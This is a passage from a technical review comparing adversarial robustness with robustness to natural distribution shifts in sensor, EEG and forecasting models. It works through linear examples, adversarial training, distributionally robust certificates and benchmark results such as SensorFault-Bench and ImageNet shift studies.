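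Windmann and colleagues argue that adversarial tests miss realistic shifts, but they tested forecasting models rather than classifiers. Their ten disturbances also include no gradient attack, so they didn't measure how far the two kinds of test disagree. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research mostly on images, takes a more moderate view. It argues that properly measured adversarial robustness can give a lower bound on robustness to random noise, but is not a useful guide when the attack's measure of size doesn't suit the natural change.

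The results for the seizure detectors fit this more moderate view best. FGSM results predicted which detectors would fail with poor electrode contact, but they would have misled a hospital whose main problem was mains hum.

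## Why does one kind of robustness not guarantee the other?

A linear classifier is enough to show how a model can resist attacks but fail when conditions change, or the reverse. Its score, w·x, is a weighted sum of the samples in a window, and it predicts the label from the sign of that score. The true label y is +1 for a damaged bearing and −1 for a healthy one. The margin, y(w·x), is positive when the prediction is correct, and its size is then how far the score can move before the prediction becomes wrong.

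### Three ways to move the score

An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε moves every sample by ε in whichever direction hurts, so all the changes add up. The margin falls by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves each sample independently, so the score moves with a standard deviation of

σ√(w₁² + … + wₙ²) = σ‖w‖₂

A change in conditions that adds the same shift s to every window moves the score by

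w·s = w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ

These terms can have either sign, so they may cancel or add up. Suppose the weights are (1, −1, 1, −1) and a window from a damaged bearing scores 0.3:

| Change | Size in each sample | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ attack | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.2 |
| Shift of (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Constant offset | 10 | 0 |

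The attack and the small shift both push the score to −0.1, so the classifier calls the bearing healthy. The noise does this about 7% of the time. The offset is a hundred times as large as the small shift but has no effect, because the weights add up to zero.

Suppose someone proves that a classifier keeps its label for a given window as long as no sample changes by more than ε. That proof also covers accidental changes of the same size, but many real shifts are far larger. When a shaft slows from 1,500 to 900 rpm, the outer-ring peak moves from 76 to 46 hertz. Two sine waves with those frequencies and an amplitude of 1, starting together, differ by 1.99 after a sixtieth of a second. If ε is 0.1, that difference is about 20 times the limit, so the proof gives no reason to expect a correct label, although the classifier may still produce one.

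A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given window its gradient plays much the same role as w. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* describes the same contrast for deep networks, where the decision boundary usually looks far away along random directions but is very close along a well-chosen one.

### A fault signal and a load signal

Suppose each window is reduced to two numbers, a fault signal and a load signal. The fault signal is 0.4y, where the label y is +1 for a damaged bearing and −1 for a healthy one, so it is weak but its sign always matches the label. The load signal is +5 under a heavy load and −5 under a light one. In the training data, most of the damaged bearings happened to run under a heavy load and most of the healthy ones under a light load, so the sign of the load signal matches the label in 90% of windows.

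One classifier uses only the sign of the fault signal, and another uses only the sign of the load signal. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can push the fault signal from 0.4 to −0.1, which changes the first classifier's answer every time. The same attacker can only push the load signal from 5 to 4.5, which leaves the second classifier's answer unchanged. In a second factory, the sign of the load signal matches the label in 10% of windows. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

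| Classifier | Training conditions | Training conditions, attacked | Second factory | Second factory, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault signal only | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Load signal only | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

The attack never changes the load classifier's answers in either factory, but most of those answers are wrong in the second factory. The fault classifier works under any load, but an attacker can always fool it. Someone choosing between them would therefore pick the load classifier after testing only against attacks, but the fault classifier after testing only in the second factory.

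No classifier can avoid this at ε = 0.5. A damaged bearing under a heavy load gives (0.4, 5) and a healthy one gives (−0.4, 5). The attacker can move both windows to (0, 5), where any classifier must give them the same label and so get at least one of them wrong. Choosing the label of the more common case gives the highest possible robust accuracy, 90%. Training for the highest robust accuracy would therefore favour the load signal.

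The conflict disappears at ε = 0.3. The fault signal never falls below 0.1, and the fault classifier is 100% accurate with or without the attack. The two kinds of robustness conflict in this example only because the budget is larger than the fault signal.

### What adversarial training does to the weights

The load signal is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. The fault signal is a core feature because it does determine the label. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) asked whether adversarial training makes models rely more on spurious features.

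Their theory covers linear regression, which predicts a number Y instead of a label. The inputs X are Gaussian with covariance Σ, and Y = X·θ* + W, where W is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ_w² and the true weights θ* are zero for every spurious feature. The attacker changes X within a budget ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε to make the squared error of the prediction X·θ as large as possible. The paper's one theorem gives the expected error under attack:

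L(θ) = (1 − 2/π)·σ_θ² + (√(2/π)·σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

Here σ_θ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + σ_w² is the expected squared error without an attack, and q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker can always choose the direction that makes the existing error worse, which adds ε‖θ‖_q to its absolute value. Squaring and averaging then gives the formula, since a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ_θ has a mean absolute value of √(2/π)·σ_θ.

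Without an attack, the true weights are best. Under attack, a smaller ‖θ‖_q can be worth some loss of accuracy, and the best weights may then include spurious features. Whether they do depends on the norm:

- Against an L1 attack, the penalty depends on the largest single weight.
- Against an L2 attack, it depends on the L2 norm of the weights.
- Against an L∞ attack, it depends on the sum of their absolute values.

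Suppose two features carry almost the same information. Splitting a weight of 1 into two weights of 0.5 lowers the largest weight to 0.5 and the L2 norm to 0.71, but the sum stays at 1. Splitting the weight therefore helps against L1 and L2 attacks but not against an L∞ attack. If the second feature is three times as large, a weight of 0.33 on that feature alone gives about the same output and also lowers the sum to 0.33. The load signal has this advantage because it is more than 12 times as large as the fault signal.

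The theorem doesn't quantify how much weight moves to the spurious features, so Moayeri and colleagues solved the problem numerically with two core and three spurious features. With L1 and L2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights grew with the budget. With L∞ attacks, it grew only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones. When they then broke the correlations at random, performance consistently fell more for models that used all five features than for models restricted to the core features.

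Two of the theory's assumptions matter for sensors. It assumes unlimited training data, and it treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, whereas load and damage both affect the same vibration samples. Because scale matters so much for L∞ attacks, normalising each channel separately may by itself change which features adversarial training favours.

### The evidence from photographs

Moayeri and colleagues tested the idea on deep networks, but only with images. They compared ordinary ResNets with 20 that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In photographs, the background is often a spurious feature. The table shows how many of the adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts when the background no longer matched the object.

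| Test | L2 training | L∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| Objects on backgrounds from random classes (ImageNet-9) | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Land birds over water and water birds over land (Waterbirds) | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The L2 results agree with the theory, and the L∞ results are close to an even split. In the ImageNet-9 test, a 50-layer ResNet trained with the largest L2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while the ordinary version lost 9.7%.

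That network was also much worse on ordinary photographs, at 56% accuracy against 76%, so a lower score on unusual ones needn't mean that it relied more on backgrounds. The researchers therefore divided each network's accuracy on new data by its accuracy on ordinary photographs. This ratio was about the same for all networks on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, but it was lower for the adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places and positions. The theory predicts this extra loss, because a new setting removes background clues such as the water around a boat, while blur leaves them in place.

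The effect also works in reverse. In another experiment, the researchers tinted small photographs slightly red or green, depending on the class. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the trained network was under attack, as long as the test images were tinted the same way. This result is similar to the load classifier's 90%.

### When attacks reduce the reliance

The trade-off isn't universal. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied classification with one core and one spurious feature, each forming two Gaussian clusters. They measure how easy a feature is to separate by m, the squared distance from a cluster's centre to the midpoint, in standard deviations. If a linear classifier gives the spurious feature a relative weight of τ, its accuracy is

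Φ((m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂))

where m₁ belongs to the core feature, m₂ to the spurious one, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The plus sign applies to windows where the two features agree, and the minus sign to windows where they conflict.

Let m₁ = m₂ = 4. A classifier that ignores the spurious feature is 97.7% accurate on all windows. A classifier that uses it with τ = 0.5 is 99.6% accurate where the features agree and 81.4% accurate where they conflict. If they agree in 90% of windows, its average accuracy is 97.8%, so even ordinary training slightly favors using the spurious feature. If they agree in only 10% of windows, the average drops to 83%.

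To see what attacks change, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on clean data, perturbed the data using a one-step attack on that classifier, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. When the spurious correlation was moderate, L∞ perturbations made the second classifier rely less on the spurious feature over a wide range of m₁ and m₂. When the correlation was extreme, this happened only if the core feature was easier to learn than the spurious one. The trade-off that Moayeri and colleagues found persisted in many other cases.

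The set-up suggests why both outcomes are possible. The attack pushes both features towards the wrong label. Where the spurious feature already indicates the wrong label, the attack pushes it further, so a classifier that relies on it makes larger errors. But the attack also weakens the core feature in every window. Which outcome occurs depends on how strong each feature is and how often they conflict. All of this evidence comes from artificial Gaussian data, on which full adversarial training gave similar results.

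### Ignoring changes that matter

Suppose a healthy bearing under a heavy load becomes damaged. The fault signal moves from −0.4 to 0.4 and the load signal stays at 5, so the load classifier's output stays the same although the correct label has changed. Researchers call this excessive invariance.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, replaced the visible content of photographs without changing any of an image network's outputs for 1,000 classes. They attribute this insensitivity partly to the cross-entropy loss, which gives a network no reason to use other features once a few predict the training labels well.

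Training against attacks can make the problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that assigns every input the same label. No perturbation can change its output, but a fault detector that labels every input "healthy" misses every fault.

More generally, let ε* be the smallest change to a signal that changes its true class. A classifier that keeps its label for every change up to a budget larger than ε* must miss that change. For the fault signal ε* is 0.4, so a budget of 0.5 causes this error. A budget below ε* avoids it but may leave the classifier sensitive to larger changes that don't matter, such as a constant offset. A distance that always put windows of the same class closer together than windows of different classes would avoid both errors. Tramèr, Behrmann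 and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

They also analyse a model much like the two-feature example. One feature has size 0.5 and defines the true label, and the other has size 1 and only correlates with that label in the training data. A classifier that uses only the larger feature gives the same prediction under L∞ perturbations of up to 0.99, although a change of just over 0.5 can alter the true label.

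Tramèr and colleagues experimented on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. One published network came with a proof that it would label at least 87% of test images correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. They altered digits within that limit to make them look like other digits, and asked 40 people to read them. The network's labels matched the readers' on 63% of 100 automatically altered digits and on 12% of 50 digits altered by hand. The proof is mathematically correct, but it rests on the assumption that an image's correct label stays the same within the limit, which was false for many of these images.

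When researchers changed only a few pixels and people saw a new digit, an undefended network agreed with them 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for five robust networks. Also training the robust networks on rotated and shifted digits made them agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

The equivalent test for sensors would be to alter a window until an expert changes the diagnosis, then check whether the network's diagnosis also changes. Without such a test, a budget based on measured noise, like the one for the CERN monitors, is safer than a round number such as 0.1 or 0.5, because ordinary noise is unlikely to change what an expert sees.

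### Attacks and random noise

The strongest case that the two problems are related comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), who argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors under attack and errors in random noise have the same origin.

For a linear classifier, this follows from the margin. The L2 distance from a window to the decision boundary is d = margin/‖w‖₂. Noise moves the score with a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂, so it causes an error with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ). Solving for d gives

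d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

We can therefore find the distance to the nearest error from a noise test alone. With noise of σ = 0.2 added to the fault signal, the fault classifier is wrong 2.3% of the time. The formula then gives d = 0.4, which is the size of the signal.

If noise with σ = 0.1 causes a 1% error rate, the nearest misclassified input is at an L2 distance of 0.23 from the original. In a bearing window of 2,048 samples, the noise has a typical L2 norm of 4.5, about 20 times that distance, because the norm grows with the square root of the number of samples, as in the 400-sample example.

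Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and on ImageNet. The nearest errors they could find lay at roughly the distances the linear formula predicts. They also applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that requires no assumption about the classifier. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy inputs lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Moving errors beyond this distance from typical noisy inputs therefore requires making errors in noise rarer.

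The theorem also holds for sensor windows, since it doesn't depend on the inputs being images. But it covers only Gaussian noise, L2 distance, and windows that already contain the noise.

The link is weaker for other kinds of change. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both improved the average result on a benchmark of image corruptions, but made networks worse at handling fog and low contrast. With the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network was 55% accurate and the ordinary one 86%. Noise spreads over all directions, so its effect on a linear score depends only on ‖w‖₂. A loss of contrast changes an image in a particular direction, so a small ‖w‖₂ may not help much.

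The results of Ford and colleagues and those of Moayeri and colleagues agree more than their conclusions suggest. Noise and blur leave the link between object and background intact, and adversarially trained networks handled them about as well as their ordinary accuracy would predict, or better. The networks did worse than predicted when that link was broken. For sensors, the nearest equivalent of noise and blur is a noisier amplifier, and the nearest equivalent of a broken link is a new pattern of loads. The only direct evidence from sensors is thin and comes from the four seizure detectors, whose losses under FGSM and under strong white noise were only weakly correlated.

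Noise tests take a few minutes and can also help check defences against attacks. Ford and colleagues tried several published defences that only masked the gradient, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. A defence that is said to stop attacks but does not improve accuracy in noise therefore deserves suspicion.

### One guarantee for every nearby shift

Distributionally robust optimisation tries to cover attacks and shifts together. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as choosing whatever performs best under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, a family of distributions that fit the available information. For a classifier with parameters θ, the problem is

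minimise over θ the maximum over P in the set of E_P[L(θ; x, y)]

where E_P is the average over windows from the distribution P, and L is the loss.

A common choice is to include every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the training data. This distance is usually the smallest average amount by which windows must move to turn one distribution into the other. The average is 0.3 whether every window moves by 0.3 or a tenth of them move by 3.

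One can also limit the largest distance any window moves, instead of the average distance. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) points out that this gives exactly the usual norm-bounded attack. In this sense, an attack is a special kind of distribution shift, and ordinary adversarial training protects against the shifts in which no window moves by more than ε.

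Training against an average limit looks hard, because the worst distribution may move some windows far and leave others alone. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the limit with a price. For each training window x₀, they look for

φ(x₀) = max over x of [L(θ; x, y) − γ · c(x, x₀)]

where c is the cost of moving x₀ to x and γ is the price per unit of cost. The attacker may move a window any distance but has to pay for it. For any γ, the average loss under every distribution within ρ is at most γρ plus the average of φ. This upper limit serves as a certificate.

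The certificate bounds the loss, which also limits the error rate. A misclassified window has a softmax probability of at most one half for the correct label, so its cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss can't exceed 0.1, at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, of windows can be misclassified.

The search for φ is easy only if the loss changes smoothly with the input and γ is high. A high γ corresponds to protection against small or moderate shifts. The common ReLU layers, which set negative values to zero, aren't smooth, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smoother alternatives. Their training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

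Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, guarantee accuracy directly, without requiring the network to be smooth. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each input before classifying it. The accuracy of this randomised classifier differs between the old and new distributions by at most erf(ρ/(2√2·σ)), where erf is the error function. With ρ = 0.1 and σ = 0.4, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points, whether the shift is adversarial or natural.

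### Which sensor changes fit?

These guarantees usually allow windows to change but assign an infinite distance to any change of label. This suits amplifier noise or a small calibration error, but it excludes concept shift, as in the gas-sensor task, and changes in how common the labels are. If 5% of training windows show a fault but only 2% do in use, changing the windows alone cannot make the two distributions match, so the distance between them is infinite. No such guarantee covers a seizure detector that moves to a hospital where seizures are rarer, even if the recordings are otherwise identical. Mehrabi and colleagues note that one can choose a distance that also allows labels to change.

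The size of the shift is a bigger obstacle. For the load agreement to fall from 90% to 10%, the load signal has to move by 10 in 80% of windows, which is an average of 8 across all windows. A guarantee that covers this shift would need ρ = 8, so it would also have to hold if the fault signal moved by 0.8 in every window. That is enough to make every damaged bearing look healthy and every healthy one look damaged, so no classifier could have a useful guarantee with ρ that large.

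A better choice of distance can help. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that small norm-bounded perturbations miss natural variation such as lighting and weather, and proposes training against models of that variation instead. For their guarantee, Kumar and colleagues similarly measure distance by the settings of a transformation, such as the strength of a colour tint. They tested it only on CIFAR-10 images. In one test, the classifier used a single randomly chosen colour channel and had a guaranteed accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. Dividing each sensor window by its own standard deviation gives the same kind of protection against a wrong gain setting.

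For vibration, the setting could be the logarithm of the shaft speed. A drop from 1,500 to 900 rpm is then a shift of log₂(1500/900) = 0.74, however much the individual samples change. If the classifier randomly stretched or compressed each window with σ = 0.74 on this scale, the loss would be at most 38 percentage points under the formula. Doubling σ would lower this limit to 20 points, but the network would then have to recognise faults in windows that were often sped up or slowed down almost threefold. The guarantee would also cover only the stretching, and Nagaswetha and Pathak's networks still made many errors after order tracking had removed the stretching.

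The assumptions fit best in a simpler problem, detecting whether any fault is present. Feng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information*, use a linear model of a system to predict its sensor readings and subtract the prediction from the measurement. What remains is a disturbance ξ and the effect of a possible fault f, which they combine into

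r = P(ξ + Vf)

The matrix V describes how faults enter the readings. The alarm sounds when ‖r‖₂² exceeds 1. The designer chooses P to make faults as detectable as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate below a set limit for every distribution of ξ within a distance ρ of the recorded disturbances.

An engineer can easily collect the data this needs, because a healthy system produces fault-free readings whenever it runs. The label also can't change, because the guarantee covers only fault-free operation. Feng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-tank system and a real battery cell. They found that tuning P to catch a known critical fault made the method worse at catching unknown ones, so the designer has to balance the two.

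This detector is linear, and the theory assumes a linear system whose behaviour stays constant over time. If the battery ages or the tanks get a new pump, the prediction becomes wrong, and the resulting errors may lie well outside the distance ρ that the designer allowed for.

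## Does training against one problem help with the other?

In theory, adversarial training can make a network rely either more or less on spurious features, so experiments are needed to find out whether it helps when conditions change. In the sensor studies below, the benefit was narrow. Adversarial training helped with random noise of about the same size as the attack, and it made brain-signal classifiers more accurate on a later day after a separate step had removed part of the shift. None of the three classifier studies tested an adversarially trained network on a machine or person that was entirely absent from training.

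### The min-max objective

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss on the training windows small even after the worst permitted change to each window:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and PGD solves it approximately. The training loop is:

1. Take a batch of training windows and add random noise between −ε and ε.
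2. Run several PGD steps against the current network to raise the loss.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered windows, using the original labels.
4. Continue with the next batch and compute new perturbations, because the network has changed.

With ten PGD steps, each update of the weights takes eleven gradient computations instead of one.

For a linear classifier, where the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, a feature xᵢ with weight wᵢ contributes

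wᵢ(y·xᵢ) − ε|wᵢ|

to the margin under attack. In the earlier example with a fault signal and a load signal, y·xᵢ is always 0.4 for the fault signal. With ε = 0.5, any positive weight on it contributes −0.1wᵢ, so training does best to set the weight to zero. With ε = 0.3 the contribution is +0.1wᵢ and the weight survives. Adversarial training therefore removes signals weaker than the budget, even if they are the ones that would still work in another factory.

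### The price on the Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained their three fault classifiers on equal amounts of normal and attacked data. They generated the attacks with PGD and chose a random budget between 0.015 and 0.30 for each window. The trained networks kept between 71% and 77% accuracy under every attack at every budget. On unaltered data, the accuracy of the temporal convolutional network (TCN) fell from 90% to 77%.

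Another defence uses an autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct clean readings from noisy ones and passes the results to the classifier. Quantisation rounds each reading to one of 32 values to try to remove small perturbations. A combined defence uses rounding to 256 values and training on FGSM perturbations with ε = 0.1. The table gives the TCN's accuracy in per cent, with ε = 0.30 for all attacks.

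| Defence | Unaltered | Random signs | FGSM | PGD | Lowest of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 42 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| Adversarial training | 77 | 76 | 74 | 73 | 72 |
| Autoencoder | 77 | 72 | 60 | 66 | 53 |
| Quantisation | 82 | 45 | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Combined defence | 89 | 76 | 75 | 42 | 42 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under random-sign perturbations from 42% to 76%, although the network had trained on PGD perturbations, not random ones. The benefit therefore extended beyond attacks, which fits the link between attacks and noise that Ford and colleagues described. But the plant, its sensors and its faults were the same in training and testing, so the result isn't evidence that adversarial training helps when operating conditions change.

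Protection against noise doesn't guarantee protection against attacks. Gradient regularisation, another of their defences, penalises the network if its output changes much over a tiny step along the gradient. With ε = 0.12, it raised the TCN's accuracy from 49% to 79% under random-sign noise but lowered it from 35% to 28% under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

The choice of training attacks also matters. When Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained the TCN only on FGSM attacks with ε = 0.1, it kept its 90% accuracy on unaltered data but had no protection at budgets of 0.05 or 0.2. FGSM moves nearly every reading by exactly ε, so the network may have learned to recognise changes of that one size. The combined defence was also trained on FGSM at a single budget, and it failed against PGD.

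### Training against warped signals

RO-TS, the method proposed in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, replaces the fixed budget with a price. The attacker maximises

L(θ; x + δ, y) − λ · d(x, x + δ)

while training adjusts θ to minimise the same quantity. Here d is the distance between the original and altered windows, and λ sets the price per unit of distance. Sinha and colleagues use a price in the same way, but RO-TS measures distance in a way that allows for time warps.

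Instead of only the cheapest alignment, as in dynamic time warping, RO-TS uses the global alignment kernel, which adds up all alignments π:

k(x, x′) = sum over π of exp(−d_π(x, x′)/ν)

The corresponding kernel distance is −ν · ln k. Suppose there are only two alignments, with total distances of 1 and 2, so the time-warping distance is 1, the smaller of the two. To two decimals, the kernel distance is 0.69 with ν = 1 and 1.00 with ν = 0.1. A small ν therefore nearly reproduces the time-warping distance, but the kernel distance changes smoothly with the signal, which makes it easier to use in gradient-based training.

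Computing the kernel over all alignments takes time proportional to the square of the window's length. RO-TS samples some alignments at each step and keeps a moving average of their contributions, so its computing time grows only in proportion to the length. The researchers sampled 15% of the alignments, and larger samples didn't improve the result.

Experiments with RO-TS used convolutional networks trained on public datasets, including heart signals and racket-sport movements, and tested them with FGSM, PGD and Gaussian noise. In most cases, RO-TS kept accuracy higher than adversarial training with FGSM or PGD. It also did better on most datasets than stability training, which trains the network to give similar outputs for a window and a slightly noisy copy.

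The choice of distance explains part of the gain. When the researchers used Euclidean distance in the same RO-TS procedure, accuracy was much lower on three datasets, including one of heart signals, and about the same on two others. Gaussian noise can represent a noisy sensor but not a new wearer or machine, and the study used the datasets' standard splits. A network trained to be insensitive to time warps might also become insensitive to the time between a damaged bearing's impacts.

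### Brain signals on a later day

Chen, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, come closest to testing a real shift. They trained networks on a person's EEG and tested them on later recordings from the same person. In one dataset, nine people imagined moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue, with the training and test sessions on different days.

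Before training, the researchers aligned each session's recordings. If each recording is a matrix Xₙ with one row per electrode, alignment computes

R = average of XₙXₙᵀ, then X̃ₙ = R^(−1/2) Xₙ

After alignment, the electrodes in every session have the same average strength and are uncorrelated on average. For example, if two uncorrelated electrodes have the values 4 and 9 on the diagonal of R, alignment divides their signals by 2 and 3. If the amplifier doubles all readings the next day, the values become 16 and 36, so alignment divides by 4 and 6 and gives the same result as before. Alignment needs no labels, and in live use the software can update R with each new recording.

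The next table shows the accuracy of EEGNet, a small convolutional network, on the later day. Guessing would give 25%. The budgets are fractions of the signal's standard deviation, and the attack is AutoAttack with ε = 0.03.

| Alignment | Training | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Ordinary | 60.8 | 7.3 |
| No | PGD, ε = 0.01 | 56.0 | 33.7 |
| Yes | Ordinary | 69.8 | 34.5 |
| Yes | PGD, ε = 0.01 | 73.3 | 51.1 |
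| Yes | PGD, ε = 0.03 | 70.7 | 58.7 |
| Yes | PGD, ε = 0.05 | 67.5 | 59.2 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings by 4.8 percentage points without alignment but raised it by 3.5 points with alignment. Alignment alone raised accuracy by 9 points, so it accounts for most of the improvement on the later day. A larger training budget gave more protection against attacks but eventually lowered ordinary accuracy below that of the aligned network without adversarial training.

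Chen and colleagues repeated the test with five datasets and three networks. When the data were aligned, adversarial training with a suitable perturbation budget (ε) improved both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack in every dataset. In a task where 60 people imagined moving their left or right hand, adding adversarial training at ε = 0.05 to alignment raised a larger network's ordinary accuracy from 68.4% to 77.2%. However, the training and test recordings in this dataset came from different parts of the same session.

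Larger networks generally benefited from larger perturbation budgets during training. EEGNet, with 1,676 parameters, was most accurate on the four-movement task with ε = 0.01. The two other networks, with 57,804 and 94,079 parameters, did best with ε = 0.03. The perturbations may work as extra training data, which would help most when a large network has few recordings to learn from. In the four-movement task, each person supplied only 288 training recordings. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the perturbations with random noise of the same size, so the gain on unaltered recordings may not depend on the perturbations being adversarial.

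Classifying a new person's recordings would be a harder test. The researchers pre-trained networks on other people's recordings, but then continued training with labelled recordings from the person they tested. With this setup, adversarial training raised EEGNet's accuracy on the four-movement task from 74.3% to 76.4%. The researchers left testing on people without labelled recordings to future work, and they expect it to be very challenging.

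### Sensor faults in forecasting

The most systematic comparison of training methods for sensor faults covers forecasting, not classification. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents SensorFault-Bench, in which a model makes forecasts from 96 hours of readings. The four datasets cover air pollution in Beijing, the power output of a wind turbine, readings from an electricity transformer, and road occupancy from 862 traffic sensors. For the first two, the model predicts one quantity over the next six hours. For the other two, it predicts all channels over the next 96 hours.

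The benchmark adds one simulated fault at a time to the input and leaves the true future values unchanged. The fault's severity varies evenly from zero to the maximum listed in this table, where "SD" means a channel's standard deviation in the training data.

| Fault | Effect at full severity |
|---|---|
| Drift | Readings shift by up to 0.75 SD |
| Attenuation | The signal shrinks to a quarter of its size |
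| Noise | Gaussian noise of 1 SD |
| Spike | One reading per channel jumps by 7.5 SD |
| Time stretch | Part of the window slows down fivefold |
| Time compression | Part of the window speeds up tenfold, then the last value repeats |
| Stuck sensor | One value fills the whole window |
| Missing data | Half the window is missing in all channels |

Missing data affects every channel. The other faults affect at most half of the eligible channels, with the number rising with severity.

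The main score, called degradation, is the mean squared error with a fault divided by the error without it. On the wind-turbine data, a forecaster that repeats the last value has an error of 0.389 on clean input and 0.514 under its worst fault, so its degradation is 0.514/0.389 = 1.32. The benchmark reports this score for each model's worst fault, together with both errors.

Windmann and colleagues applied seven methods to up to five forecasting networks. PGD adversarial training and randomised training, which adds random perturbations, reduced degradation most on the pollution and wind-turbine data. Faults that change the recorded values, especially noise, did the most damage on those datasets. PGD also changes values by small amounts, so training against it could plausibly help there.

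On the traffic data, missing or stuck readings did the most damage. Fault augmentation, which trains on seven simulated faults similar but not identical to the test faults, reduced degradation on this data in all three training runs, each with a different random seed. On the pollution and wind-turbine data, it helped in some runs and did harm in others.

PGD training lowered the absolute errors on the traffic data but raised degradation, the ratio of the error under a fault to the clean error. For example, if the clean error falls from 0.50 to 0.45 and the error under a fault falls from 0.60 to 0.55, degradation rises from 1.20 to 1.22 even though the forecasts are more accurate in both cases. An operator who wants accurate forecasts would prefer the model with the lower errors.

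Reversible instance normalisation was the clearest failure. It scales each window using the window's mean and standard deviation, then restores them in the forecast. Average degradation rose by 0.05 on the pollution data, 0.11 on the wind turbine data, 0.12 on the transformer data and 0.27 on the traffic data. The average error under the worst fault also rose on all four datasets, although the clean error fell on the transformer and traffic data. One possible reason is that a fault changes the window's mean or standard deviation, and the method carries that false value into the forecast. A classifier doesn't restore these values in its output, so normalisation may harm it less.

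Averaging several models was the most consistent way to reduce errors, but no method helped in every case. Choosing a model by its clean error was risky because PatchTST, a transformer, had the lowest clean error on the traffic data but the second-highest degradation. Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecasting model, had the highest degradation on both the traffic and transformer data. Its clean error matched that of repeating the last value on the pollution data and was higher on the wind-turbine data.

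Which fault does the most damage can depend as much on the type of forecast as on the equipment. Windmann and colleagues changed the electrical transformer task so that the networks predicted only oil temperature over 96 hours, while the inputs and faults stayed the same. For all seven forecasters, the worst fault changed from missing or stuck readings to altered values. Classifiers produce yet another type of output, so the ranking of training methods may not carry over to them. The researchers also advise testing against faults recorded on the actual system, since their severity levels don't estimate how often or how badly real sensors fail.

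### Earlier evidence from photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested, on a much larger scale, whether image classifiers' robustness to attacks carries over to natural shifts. It evaluated 204 networks under 213 test conditions. Some networks were trained normally, some had defences against attacks or image corruptions, and some were trained on far more data.

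To separate robustness from general accuracy, the researchers fitted a curve β that predicts a network's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on ordinary data, using only networks without special defences. Effective robustness is then

ρ = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ordinary data)

They also measured relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same network without the defence. Suppose a defence lowers ordinary accuracy from 90% to 80% and shifted accuracy from 76% to 75%. If β(80%) is 66%, effective robustness is +9 points, but relative robustness is −1 point. The defended network loses 5 points in the new conditions, compared with 14 for the undefended network, but is still less accurate there.

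One of the shifts was ImageNetV2, a new set of test photographs collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test. Among networks with defences or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks and 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise. A network's resistance to attacks therefore barely predicted how well it would handle the new photographs.

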